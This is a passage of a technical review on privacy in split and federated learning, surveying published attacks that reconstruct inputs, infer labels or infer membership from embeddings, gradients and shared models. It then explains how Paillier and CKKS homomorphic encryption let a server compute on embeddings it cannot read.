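# Cryptographic protection of intermediate representations in split and federated learning

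## Who computes what, and what each party sees

Split learning and federated learning train one neural network on data that several parties hold separately. Privacy law may bar hospitals from sharing patient records with each other, yet a network trained on all the hospitals' records usually predicts better than one trained on a single hospital's. Gupta and Raskar measured this difference in the paper that introduced split learning, *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (2018), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs. A network trained on one party's tenth of the data classified 72.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.5% for a network trained on the data of all ten parties.

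In both methods, the raw records stay where they are and the parties exchange other numbers instead. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights, called parameters, to turn the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers an inner layer computes from an input are called an embedding (also an activation, intermediate representation or smashed data). During training, a computer runs a record forward through the layers to get a prediction and compares it with the correct answer, called the label. The loss is the size of the error. The computer then works backward through the layers to find the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if a given parameter or embedding value changed a little. It uses the gradient to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss.

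Embeddings, gradients and trained parameters depend on the private records, so anyone who can read them may be able to infer something about those records. Encryption and related techniques let parties compute with these values while keeping them unreadable. How the parties divide the network determines which values need hiding and from whom.

### One patient's record in four arrangements

Take a patient whose hospital holds a scan, x, and a diagnosis, y. In plain split learning the hospital is the client. It computes the first layers of the network, the bottom model f, and a company with more computing power runs the rest, the top model g, on its server. The last layer on the hospital's side is the cut layer. One training step goes as follows:

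1. The hospital computes the embedding z = f(x) and sends z and the diagnosis y to the server.
2. The server computes the prediction g(z), compares it with y to get the loss L, and updates the top model.
3. The server sends back ∂L/∂z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding.
4. The hospital uses that gradient to update the bottom model.

By the chain rule, these are the same calculations that a single machine would perform on the uncut network. Consistent with this, Gupta and Raskar found accuracies within about 0.1 percentage points of ordinary training on four image datasets. When several hospitals participate, they take turns. Each first fetches the bottom model as the previous hospital left it, so they all come to hold the same bottom model.

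An embedding can contain more numbers than the input. In an example from *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), the client's layers turn a CIFAR-10 photograph of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) into an embedding of 4,096. The client sends a new embedding of the same photograph on every pass through the data, so the server collects many versions of the embedding as the bottom model changes.

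Plain split learning gives the server the diagnosis, which for many patients is the most sensitive item in the record. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) recommended a U-shaped arrangement for such cases, in which the hospital keeps the first and last layers and the server runs only the middle. The hospital sends the embedding to the server, receives the server's output, finishes the prediction and computes the loss. It then sends the server the gradient for the server's output, and the server returns the gradient for the original embedding. This adds a second round trip to every step. *TL++* (2026), a protocol that protects embeddings and gradients at the cut layer, leaves the labels with the server for a similar reason and lists label sharing as a separate privacy assumption.

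Labels can leak through gradients even when they never leave their owner. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained a small U-shaped network to recognise twelve physical activities from motion sensors, with the labels kept by their owner. A simple classifier trained on a few labelled examples could identify the activity from the gradients alone, with a balanced accuracy (the average over the twelve classes) of 0.917, compared with 0.083 for guessing.

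Horizontal federated learning divides the work differently. Many hospitals hold the same kind of record for different patients, and every one of them runs the whole network, bottom and top. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed the standard procedure, federated averaging, at Google for use on phones. In each round the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains on its own records, often for several passes, and returns its changed parameters wₖ. The server then averages them with the weights nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of records that client k holds and n is the total:

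w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Our patient's scan, diagnosis and embedding stay inside the hospital. Only the patient's influence on wₖ leaves, mixed with that of the hospital's other patients. After training, each client can use the model without help from the others.

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people. Vepakomma and colleagues gave the example of a radiology centre with a patient's scans, a pathology laboratory with the test results, and a server that trains the model for diagnosis. The party with the labels is the label holder, and the others are feature parties. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) calls the label holder the active party and the feature parties passive parties.

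The parties first identify the patients they have in common, usually with private set intersection, a protocol that reveals only the shared names. Each feature party k then runs its bottom model on its own features and sends the embedding Hₖ to the label holder. The label holder joins the embeddings, runs the top model, computes the loss L and returns to each feature party the gradient for its embedding, ∂L/∂Hₖ. The label holder may also have its own features and bottom model. In some systems the top model is a fixed formula with no trainable parameters.

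After training, the model remains split among the parties, so every prediction needs all of them. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that asks a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre for embeddings each time someone applies for a policy. The insurer therefore keeps receiving embeddings of new people for as long as it uses the model.

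Researchers disagree about how much a feature party knows about the task. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that it knows the label categories and how many there are. Zhao and colleagues object that the label holder has no duty to disclose either, and that in practice a feature party is unlikely to know even the number of classes. That may be true of the insurer's suppliers, but hospitals that sign an agreement to work together on a diagnosis will probably know what the model predicts. A design is therefore fragile if it is safe only when feature parties don't know this.

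### What each party can read without encryption

The table sets out the four arrangements as they run with no cryptographic protection against the participants themselves.

| Arrangement | Party | Holds | Can read from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split learning | Client | Its inputs and labels; bottom model | Gradients for its own embeddings; the bottom model as the previous client left it |
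| Split learning | Server | Top model | Every client's embeddings and labels |
| U-shaped split learning | Client | Its inputs and labels; first and last layers | The server's outputs for its own inputs; gradients for its own embeddings |
| U-shaped split learning | Server | Middle layers | Every client's embeddings; the gradients for the server's outputs |
| Horizontal federated learning | Client | Its inputs and labels; a copy of the whole model | The averaged model, in each round it joins |
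| Horizontal federated learning | Server | The averaged model | Each selected client's trained parameters, in every round |
| Vertical federated learning | Feature party | Its features; its bottom model | Gradients for its own embeddings; which people the parties have in common |
| Vertical federated learning | Label holder | Labels; top model; sometimes features and a bottom model | Every feature party's embeddings; which people the parties have in common |

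### White-box and black-box access

An attacker who can read parameters or embeddings is in a stronger position than a customer who only receives predictions. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) defines the two positions for a model f(x; W) with parameters W. An attacker with black-box access, such as a paying user of an online prediction service, can submit any input x and obtain the output f(x; W), but cannot see W or any intermediate step. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including W, and can compute the output of every hidden layer for any input, as well as the gradient of the loss on any record whose label the attacker knows or guesses.

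Nasr and colleagues measured how much the extra access helps an attacker tell whether a given image was in a network's training data. They attacked a publicly available network that sorts images into 100 classes. A black-box attack was right 54.5% of the time, only slightly better than random guessing, while their white-box attack was right 74.3% of the time.

Unless a cryptographic method prevents it, a party that joins a collaboration gets white-box access to at least part of the model, because it must hold the parameters of the layers it trains and receive gradients for them. In horizontal federated learning, every client gets a complete copy of the model in each round it joins. Access is partial in split and vertical learning. A feature party can run and inspect its own bottom model but cannot see the top one. The server or label holder has the top model and the embeddings that enter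 it, but not the bottom models that produced them. Neither has white-box access in the strict sense, which requires all of W, but both can read things that a black-box attacker cannot. Here, "white-box attack" therefore means any attack that uses parameters, embeddings or gradients, even from only part of a network.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that an outsider who partly compromises a phone carrying the finished model can query it, while one who takes over the phone completely can read the model's parameters.

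### What attackers want and what they may do

Inference attacks have three main aims. The first is to reconstruct the input, such as the scan behind an embedding. The server in split learning and the label holder in vertical learning are the natural attackers here, since both receive an embedding for each record. The second is to infer labels, which the server in the U-shaped arrangement and the feature parties may attempt because they lack them. The third is membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. This does harm when everyone in the training set shares a sensitive trait. For example, knowing that someone was a patient in a cancer study reveals their illness. Membership inference matters most in horizontal learning, where each client keeps its own list of patients. In vertical learning, the parties already know from the matching step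 which people they have in common, so they have little left to infer about membership. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks on split learning, adds the model's architecture and parameters to the things that need protection.

How much an attacker can achieve also depends on whether it follows the protocol. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") party follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Most protocols in this field defend only against semi-honest parties. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. In a federated experiment by Nasr and colleagues, a semi-honest server identified the clients' training records with 79.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 82.1% when the server altered the parameters it sent out, and to 87.3% when it also cut one client off from the others' updates. A malicious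 party may also have aims other than inference. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the wearable maker could tamper with its embeddings to get an ineligible applicant approved, and keeping those embeddings secret would not prevent this.

Parties of either kind may also collude by combining what they know. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) distinguishes collusion between the server and some participants from collusion among participants alone. Security definitions usually treat the colluders as one attacker. *FastSecAgg* (2020), a protocol for summing clients' updates, treats the internal state and all the messages of the server and up to T clients as a single joint view, and requires that this view reveal nothing about the other clients' updates beyond what follows from the sum. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) sets the same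 kind of requirement for joint computation in general.

Collusion can defeat a protection that seems sound against each party alone. Gupta and Raskar argued that the server in split learning could not feasibly reverse an embedding, because it does not know the bottom model's parameters and would have to search too many possibilities. They granted that the server could build a decoder if a client revealed those parameters. But in their scheme for several clients, every client has the same bottom model, so one client working with the server can expose the inputs of all the others.

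Liu and colleagues rank protocols for vertical federated learning by how much the parties can read. In basic protocols, the parties exchange embeddings and gradients unencrypted, as in the table above. Stronger protocols encrypt these exchanges but let each party read its own model and that model's gradients. The strictest protocols hide even the trained models from the parties that use them and reveal only the final predictions.

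The protocols in the following sections use two strategies, which correspond roughly to the second and the last of these levels. One keeps embeddings unreadable to whoever computes on them, so that a server can run its layers on a patient's embedding without being able to reconstruct the scan. This strategy relies mainly on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted values. The other hides local models and other clients' embeddings from the participants, for instance by splitting each value into random-looking shares, so that joining the collaboration no longer gives them white-box access.

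## What readable embeddings, gradients and local models give away

Encryption stops an inference attack only if it hides something the attacker has to read. Some attacks need the embeddings sent across the cut layer, and others need the gradients sent back. A third kind needs only a model that the attacker holds as a normal participant, so encrypting the messages does little against it.

### Steering the client's model

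Gupta and Raskar had argued that a server could not reverse an embedding without knowing the bottom model's parameters. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) showed that a malicious server can. The client updates its bottom model with whatever gradient the server sends, so the server can shape the parameters without seeing them. Their attack, feature-space hijacking, works even if the server doesn't know the bottom model's architecture or what the network is for. The server needs some unlabelled data of the same general kind as the client's, such as other people's faces if the client trains on faces.

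The server trains three networks of its own. A pilot network P turns images into embeddings, a decoder Q turns embeddings back into images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an embedding came from P rather than from the client's bottom model f. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The server takes some of its own images u and adjusts P and Q to bring Q(P(u)) closer to u.
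2. The client sends the embeddings f(x) of its private images x. The server adjusts D to give P(u) a high score and f(x) a low one.
3. The server ignores the agreed task and sends the client the gradient of log(1 − D(f(x))). This loss falls when D mistakes the client's embeddings for the pilot network's.
4. The client updates f as usual, which makes its embeddings more like those of P.

After enough training steps, the server feeds the client's embeddings to its own decoder Q, and the output Q(f(x)) approximates x. Ideally f(x) would equal P(x) for every private image, but the server cannot train for that because it never sees x. The discriminator only makes the two sets of embeddings overlap as a whole, which was enough in the experiments for Q to approximately reconstruct the images.

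Pasquini and colleagues accurately reconstructed handwritten digits and pictures of clothing after about 1,000 steps, characters from many alphabets after 2,000, and celebrity faces after 3,000. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error. The attack also worked when the server's own images did not closely match the client's. In one test, the server had images from 10 categories and the client had images from 200, about 190 of them new to the server. The reconstructions had wrong colours and missing details but were recognisable. The attack also recovered photographs of skin lesions when the server had a separate public set of only 900 images.

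The U-shaped arrangement gives no protection against this attack. The server can send made-up values to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient the client returns, and continue the attack. It can also infer a single attribute instead of reconstructing the whole image by replacing the decoder with a classifier, though it needs examples labelled with that attribute. In tests on faces, this revealed the person's gender with more than 90% accuracy.

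Researchers disagree about whether a client would notice the hijacking. Pasquini and colleagues thought detection would be hard because the client never sees the whole network. In the U-shaped arrangement, the server could train an extra network on the real task to send the client plausible outputs. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, consider hijacking easy to detect and cite later methods that inspect the server's gradients. In their experiments, the loss on the agreed task also fell much more slowly under hijacking than in honest training.

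### Imitating the client's model

Zhu and colleagues then showed that a semi-honest server can get similar results without altering the training, so the client has nothing to detect. In their attack, SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization), the server trains a simulator s to imitate the client's bottom model, and a decoder for the simulator's embeddings. The server needs labelled images (x′, y′) from the same classes as the client's data.

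After each normal training step, the server freezes its top model g and trains s on its own images x′ so that g(s(x′)) predicts their labels y′. Because g has been trained to predict labels from the client's embeddings, this pushes s towards producing similar embeddings. At the same time, the server trains the decoder to reconstruct x′ from s(x′), and applies it to the embeddings that the client sends.

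This simple version fails. The simulator fits the server's own images too closely, and the decoder reconstructs those well but the client's badly. SDAR therefore adds a discriminator d₁ that tries to tell the simulator's embeddings from the client's, and the simulator learns to fool it by minimising

ℓ(g(s(x′)), y′) + λ₁ · ℓ_BCE(d₁(s(x′)), 1)

The first term is the loss on the agreed task. The second, weighted by λ₁, is small when d₁ classifies the simulator's embedding as real. Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.02 in plain split learning. A second discriminator plays the same role for the decoder by comparing its reconstructions with real images. Removing the first discriminator raised the reconstruction error from 0.021 to 0.058, while removing the second raised it only to 0.023.

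These errors are mean squared differences between original and reconstructed pixel values, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An error of 0.021 means that a typical pixel value is off by about 0.15. The following table gives the errors on CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer network. It includes PCAT and UnSplit, two other passive attacks that Zhu and colleagues ran for comparison. PCAT also trains a simulator, but without discriminators. UnSplit uses no auxiliary data and searches for an input and parameters that together would produce the observed embedding.

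| Layers held by the client | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| 11 of 20 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| 13 of 20 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.066 |

UnSplit's images were unrecognisable at every cut, so an error of about 0.067 means the attack failed on this dataset. SDAR's images were almost perfect at the shallowest cut and still clear at the deepest, where they looked only slightly worse than those from feature-space hijacking.

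The attack also works when the server has poor auxiliary data or does not know the bottom model's architecture. The error rose from 0.021 to 0.030 when the server had a twentieth as many images as the client, and was 0.026 when the architecture was unknown. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, removing ten classes from the server's images raised the error from 0.022 to 0.033. Unlike hijacking, the attack requires that the server's images have labels and include no classes that the client's data lack.

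In the U-shaped arrangement, the server also trains an imitation of the client's last layers. SDAR randomly changes some of the server's labels to stop this imitation from memorising the server's own data. The server reconstructed images about as well as before and also inferred around 98% of the client's CIFAR-10 labels.

### How leakage depends on the layer

The errors in the table rise with depth because later layers discard more of the detail in the image. But using depth as a defence leaves the client with more of the computing that split learning is supposed to move to the server. When the client ran all the convolutional layers, it did nearly all the computing and left the server with about 650 parameters, yet SDAR's error was still falling when training ended.

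Zhu and colleagues also doubled and halved the number of filters in each layer and found that wider networks leaked more, since their embeddings contain more numbers. They argue that earlier studies made attacks look easier than they were by testing unusually wide networks with shallow cuts. Their own attack, SDAR, is more worrying because it succeeded against a narrower network with a deeper cut.

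*What Your Features Reveal* (2026) extends these findings to other architectures with an attack that reconstructs images from embeddings taken at various layers of five types of network, including the Swin Transformer and the object detector YOLO11. The attack needs only a few images paired with their embeddings. Zhu and colleagues note that a trained network is easier to attack than one still in training, because its bottom model no longer changes. That matters for vertical learning, where embeddings of new people keep arriving after training ends.

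A semi-honest server can also try to copy the client's bottom model. *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (2026) presents VENOM, which trains a copy to reproduce the embeddings the server has observed and which of them lie close to one another. Matching these relationships makes the attack effective against defences that perturb the embeddings, because the perturbed values still preserve enough of them.

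Clients can try to remove private detail from embeddings instead of encrypting them, but this lowers the network's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested a defence that penalises statistical dependence between an image and its embedding. The strongest setting raised SDAR's error on CIFAR-100 from 0.022 to 0.043, but reduced the network's accuracy on its training data from 96% to 75%. Encryption preserves all the information in the embedding while preventing the server from reading it or anything that a decoder computes from it.

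Hiding embeddings from the server does not stop a malicious client. Pasquini and colleagues adapted an attack from federated learning in which a client trains a generator, a network that produces artificial images. The client sends these images through the shared network as if they were training data and uses the returned gradients to make them look more like a chosen class. Each step would normally change the server's layers and spoil the attack, so the client multiplies its gradient by 0.00001 before sending it and divides the gradient the server returns by the same number.

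With ten honest clients and one attacker, the generator learned to produce typical examples of the target class. These reveal little about any one person when the class is a handwritten digit, but in a face-recognition dataset where each class is one person, they are pictures of that person. To prevent this attack, a protocol has to withhold the gradients from the client, or at least restrict how the client can use them.

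### Labels from the sign of a gradient

Feature parties in vertical learning want the labels, and sometimes a single number gives one away. Suppose that each feature party k sends a one-number embedding Hₖ and the label holder has no trainable layers. It adds the numbers to get z = Σₖ Hₖ and turns the sum into a probability that the label y is 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, the logistic loss, is

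L = −y log σ(z) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))

Its derivative with respect to σ(z) is (σ(z) − y) / [σ(z)(1 − σ(z))], and the derivative of σ(z) with respect to z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Multiplying the two gives

∂L/∂z = σ(z) − y

Since z is a plain sum, every feature party receives this number as the gradient for its embedding. If the prediction is 0.7, the gradient is −0.3 for label 1 and +0.7 for label 0. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a negative gradient means label 1 and a positive gradient means label 0, however accurate the model is. The feature party can read the label in the first round without any auxiliary data.

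The party can also infer the label when there are more than two classes, if it receives a gradient for each class score. The gradient is the predicted probability for every wrong class and the predicted probability minus 1 for the right one, so only the right class has a negative value. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *LEA* that this attack is up to 100% accurate. The gradient calculation does not support the claim in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that the attack is generally limited to two classes.

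A trainable top model makes the gradient harder to interpret. The gradient becomes (σ(z) − y) · ∂z/∂Hₖ, and the feature party does not know the second factor. If the top model is a single linear layer, that factor is the same for every record, so the gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions and one known label reveals the rest. With deeper top models and more classes, a gradient's direction indicates its label less clearly. In *Revisiting*, an attack that sorted gradients by direction had very low accuracy on handwritten digits, which have ten classes, and sometimes did worse than random guessing.

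Averaging gradients over several records also helps hide the labels. Two records with predictions of 0.7 and opposite labels have an average gradient of +0.2, which does not reveal which record has which label. But Jiang and colleagues list attacks that recover labels even from batch averages, including some that work when the parties encrypt the messages they exchange.

### Labels from a trained bottom model

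A feature party also keeps a bottom model that has learned indirectly from the labels. Fu and colleagues used this in a 2022 attack called model completion, which Jiang and colleagues summarise. The feature party adds its own top model to the trained bottom model and trains the combined model on a few records whose labels it knows. It can then predict the labels of the remaining records. A semi-honest party can run the passive version. In the active version, the party updates its bottom model with a malicious method instead of the normal one, to make that model more useful for the attack.

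How well this works depends on how much the bottom model has learned about the labels. *Revisiting* (2026) argues that it learns very little. The paper estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Across five image datasets, the highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest value in the bottom model. The paper concludes that bottom models mostly extract features and that the top model maps those features to labels.

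The measurements support this better than the proof does. The proof treats the label as an output of the network's last layer, which is true of the predicted label but not of the real one. The real label exists beforehand, and a layer cannot contain more information about it than the layer's input does. The measurements probably reflect how easily the label can be read from a layer, which is still what matters to an attacker.

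The paper's most striking result is mostly an effect of rescaling. The reported accuracy of model completion fell from 93.9% to 18.7% when the task changed from recognising ten digits to telling odd from even. The paper rescales the second figure so that random guessing counts as 10% in both tasks. On that scale, a perfect attack on the odd-or-even task scores only 20%. A score of 18.7% means the attack got about 93% of the labels right, so it hardly weakened on this dataset.

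Moving the cut layer gives clearer evidence, because the task stays the same. Shifting the cut three layers towards the input reduced the accuracy of model completion from 53% to 26% on CINIC-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, and from 84% to 65% on photographs of house numbers. The full model's accuracy barely changed. On handwritten digits, however, the attack inferred 94% of the labels even with the earlier cut. The researchers recommend an earlier cut as a defence with no drawbacks, but SDAR's results suggest that, while it protects the label holder, it makes the feature parties' inputs easier to reconstruct from the embeddings.

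Model completion fails without labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues designed their label enumeration attack to work without them. The attack assumes that the feature party knows the number of classes, n, and that the party's records fall into natural groups that match the classes.

1. The party sorts its records into n groups by similarity.
2. It lists every way of assigning the n labels to the groups and makes a copy of its starting model for each.
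3. It computes the first training gradient of each copy, using the assigned labels.
4. It compares these with the first gradient from the real training. The closest match in direction shows which assignment is probably right.
5. It trains the matching copy fully and uses it to predict labels.

The comparison has to use the first round because two networks trained on the same data can end up with very different parameters. With ten classes, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible assignments. A faster version handles two groups at a time and needs only 90 + 56 + 30 + 12 + 2 = 190 trial models.

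On a breast cancer dataset, a party with 6 of the 30 measurements inferred 92% of the diagnoses, while the joint neural network was right 97% of the time. On handwritten digits, the attack was more than 80% accurate. Both datasets are favourable to the attacker. The cancer records fall into groups that match the diagnoses 93% of the time, and there are only two ways to assign the two diagnoses to the groups. Photographs are harder to group. In *Revisiting*, a simpler attack that clustered embeddings was right for 86% of handwritten digits but only 19% of CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%.

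Another restriction applies when the label holder has a trainable top model. The feature party must then add a top layer of its own, and the comparison requires both top models to start with positive weights. A label holder that initialises its model in the usual way, with a mixture of positive and negative weights, does not meet this condition.

### Who was in the training data

In horizontal learning, clients send trained parameters instead of embeddings. In the simplest case, where a hospital updates a logistic model on a single patient's record, these parameters can reveal the record exactly. If the server knows the step size, it can work out the gradients from the change in the parameters. The gradient for the model's constant term is σ(z) − y, and the gradient for each weight is that same number multiplied by the patient's value for the feature. If the constant term's gradient is −0.3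 and the age weight's gradient is −16.2, dividing the second by the first gives the patient's age, 54.

Federated averaging mixes many patients and many steps, so this division no longer works. But membership inference is still possible because the model responds differently to records it has trained on. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those records, which pushes their gradients towards zero. In 2018, Nasr and colleagues exploited this by running a candidate record through the model, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter, and passing the result to a second network trained to distinguish members from non-members.

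The next table compares this with attacks that used only the model's outputs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data and network | Final output only | Outputs of all layers | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
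| Shopping records | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

The paper's introduction gives a figure of 54.5% for the black-box attack on DenseNet, which would mean that white-box access adds 20 percentage points. The table shows a gain of about 7 points, which is more consistent with its other rows.

For membership inference, reading the hidden layers' outputs as well as the final output added almost nothing. Gradients added between 1 and 7 points, but an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute them. A protocol that hides embeddings but gives everyone the parameters would therefore do little against membership inference. Hiding the parameters removes the advantage from gradients, but attacks that use only the final output would remain possible.

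The main experiments assumed an attacker who already knew half of the CIFAR-100 training images. But when the attacker had a mixture of training and other images without knowing which were which, the attack on DenseNet was still right 71.2% of the time.

In the federated experiments with four participants, a client that saw only the averaged model identified members of the training data with 72.2% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for the semi-honest server. A protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates would give it roughly the client's view, so these figures suggest that the protocol would remove only part of the leak. With AlexNet, a client's accuracy was 89.0% when there were two participants and 67.2% when there were five. With only two, a client can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's model.

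A malicious client can infer more accurately whether another client has a particular record if it interferes with training instead of only observing it. It changes its own parameters to increase the loss on that record, then uploads them. If another client has the record, that client's training quickly brings the loss back down; otherwise the loss stays high. On DenseNet, this raised the accuracy of the inference from 72.2% to 76.7%.

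### What each attack needs

| Attack | Attacker | Values the attacker reads | Auxiliary data | Passive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-space hijacking | Server | Embeddings | Unlabelled data of the same kind | No |
| SDAR | Server | Embeddings; its own part of the model; labels, if the client shares them | Labelled data from the client's classes | Yes |
| Generating typical examples of a class | Client | Shared client layers; gradients from the server | None | No |
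| Gradient sign | Feature party | Gradient for each record's embedding or class scores | None | Yes |
| Model completion | Feature party | Its own trained bottom model | A few labelled records | Passive and active versions |
| Label enumeration | Feature party | First-round gradient of its own model | None, but it must know the number of classes | Yes |
| Membership inference by the server | Server | Each client's parameters | Candidate records; data that include some members | Passive and active versions |
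| Membership inference by a client | Client | Averaged model | Candidate records; data that include some members | Passive and active versions |

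## How to compute on an embedding without reading it

Suppose a client's embedding is (2, −1) and the server's next layer multiplies it by the weights (3, 4) and adds the products to get 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2. A real layer does the same with thousands of numbers and many sets of weights. If the server can do this without seeing the embedding, it has nothing to feed into a decoder like the ones used in feature-space hijacking or SDAR. Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing both allow this, but they rely on different assumptions to keep the embedding hidden.

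### Adding encrypted numbers with Paillier

Paillier (1999), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*, designed a scheme that lets anyone add encrypted whole numbers. In the simplest version, it works as follows ("mod" means the remainder after division):

1. Key generation: the client picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. The secret key is λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1.
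2. Encryption: to encrypt a number m between 0 and n − 1, the client picks a random r and computes c = (1 + n)ᵐ · rⁿ mod n².
3. Decryption: the client computes c^λ mod n², subtracts 1, divides by n, and then divides by λ modulo n.

Decryption works because r^(nλ) always equals 1 modulo n², so the random factor disappears and leaves (1 + n)^(mλ), which equals 1 + mλn modulo n². The random factor makes the same number encrypt differently each time. Without it, a server expecting a diagnosis of 0 or 1 could encrypt both and see which one matched.

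Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their exponents, so the product is an encryption of the sum of the two hidden numbers. Raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies its hidden number by k. The server needs only these two operations to apply its weights.

With the toy primes 5 and 7, n is 35, n² is 1,225 and λ is 12. The client's embedding is (2, −1), and −1 is encoded as 34 because the two are equal modulo 35. Using r = 2 and r = 3, the client encrypts the two entries as 53 and 187. The server applies its weights, 3 and 4, by computing 53³ × 187⁴ mod 1,225 = 72, and returns the result. The client computes 72¹² mod 1,225 = 841, then (841 − 1)/35 = 24, and finally 24/12 = 2, which equals 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1).

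The client holds the secret key in this example, and the server must not have it because it could then decrypt the embedding. The server could work out λ by factoring n, which is easy when n is 35 but impractical when n is hundreds of digits long. Paillier proved that the ciphertexts reveal nothing about the encrypted numbers if no efficient algorithm can tell n-th powers modulo n² from other numbers.

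The server may also want to hide its weights, but the ciphertext 72 reveals some information about them. Its random factor is 2³ × 3⁴ mod 35 = 18, which the client can recover with its key and use to test guesses at the weights. The server can prevent this by multiplying the ciphertext by rⁿ for a new random r, which changes the ciphertext but not the number it encrypts.

Paillier cannot multiply two encrypted numbers, so a server using it to run a neural network has to know the weights. Its ciphertexts are also large. With an n of 2,048 bits, each one takes 4,096 bits, so encrypting each number separately would increase the 4,096-number embedding in the *LightSplit* example from about 16 kilobytes to 2 megabytes.

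### Encrypting a whole embedding with CKKS

CKKS avoids both problems by accepting small errors. Cheon, Kim and colleagues designed it for real numbers (*Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*). *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes it as the main homomorphic scheme in machine learning today.

A CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers, each in its own slot. The client multiplies the numbers by a scale factor Δ and finds a polynomial m with whole-number coefficients whose values at certain fixed points are very close to the scaled numbers. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so one operation acts on all the slots at once. A polynomial with N coefficients has room for N/2 numbers, and in practice one ciphertext can hold about 32,000.

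The secret key is a polynomial s with small coefficients. The public key is a pair (k₀, k₁), where k₁ is random and k₀ = −k₁s + e for a small random error e. To encrypt m, the client picks a small random v and small errors e₀ and e₁, and computes

c₀ = v·k₀ + m + e₀ and c₁ = v·k₁ + e₁

All of this is modulo a large number q. To decrypt, the client computes

c₀ + c₁·s = m + (v·e + e₀ + e₁·s)

The terms containing k₁ cancel, leaving the message plus a little noise. Security depends on this noise because it makes k₀ hard to distinguish from a random polynomial for anyone who doesn't know s. Earlier schemes kept the noise separate from the message, but Cheon and colleagues treat it as another rounding error, like those in ordinary computer arithmetic. Because the noise depends on s, sharing decrypted results can expose the key.

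To apply the weights, the server multiplies the encrypted (2, −1) by (3, 4) slot by slot to get (6, −4). It then rotates the slots to get (−4, 6) and adds the two lists, which gives (2, 2). With 1,024 slots, the server needs ten rounds of rotation and addition instead of one, because each round halves the number of partial sums.

Two ciphertexts can also be multiplied, so the weights can be encrypted too. Decrypting the product would normally require s². The client therefore gives the server an evaluation key, which contains an encrypted form of s² and lets the server convert the product into a ciphertext that s can decrypt. Rotations need similar keys. The server cannot use any of these keys to decrypt. Lim and colleagues note that the conversions make rotations and products of two ciphertexts require much more computation than additions.

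Each multiplication also increases the scale. Suppose Δ is 1,000 and the client stores the number 2 as 2,000, which noise changes to 2,003. Multiplying by the weight 3, stored as 3,000, gives 6,009,000 at a scale of 1,000,000. The server therefore rescales by dividing the ciphertext by 1,000 and rounding. This leaves 6,009 at the original scale, which decrypts to 6.009 instead of 6.

Rescaling divides the modulus q by the same amount, so a ciphertext allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row, called its depth. Additions don't count toward this limit, and ordering the multiplications well uses fewer levels. For example, the server can compute x⁸ in three levels by squaring three times, instead of seven by multiplying by x repeatedly. With rescaling, the number of digits needed in q grows by a fixed amount with each level instead of doubling.

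When the levels run out, the server can refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which runs an approximate version of decryption on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. Lim and colleagues say this takes an extremely large amount of computation and is often the main bottleneck in large language models. A small network may not need it. In Kun (2026), *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, a three-layer network that detects card fraud ran without bootstrapping and lost only about two bits of precision.

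### Splitting an embedding into shares

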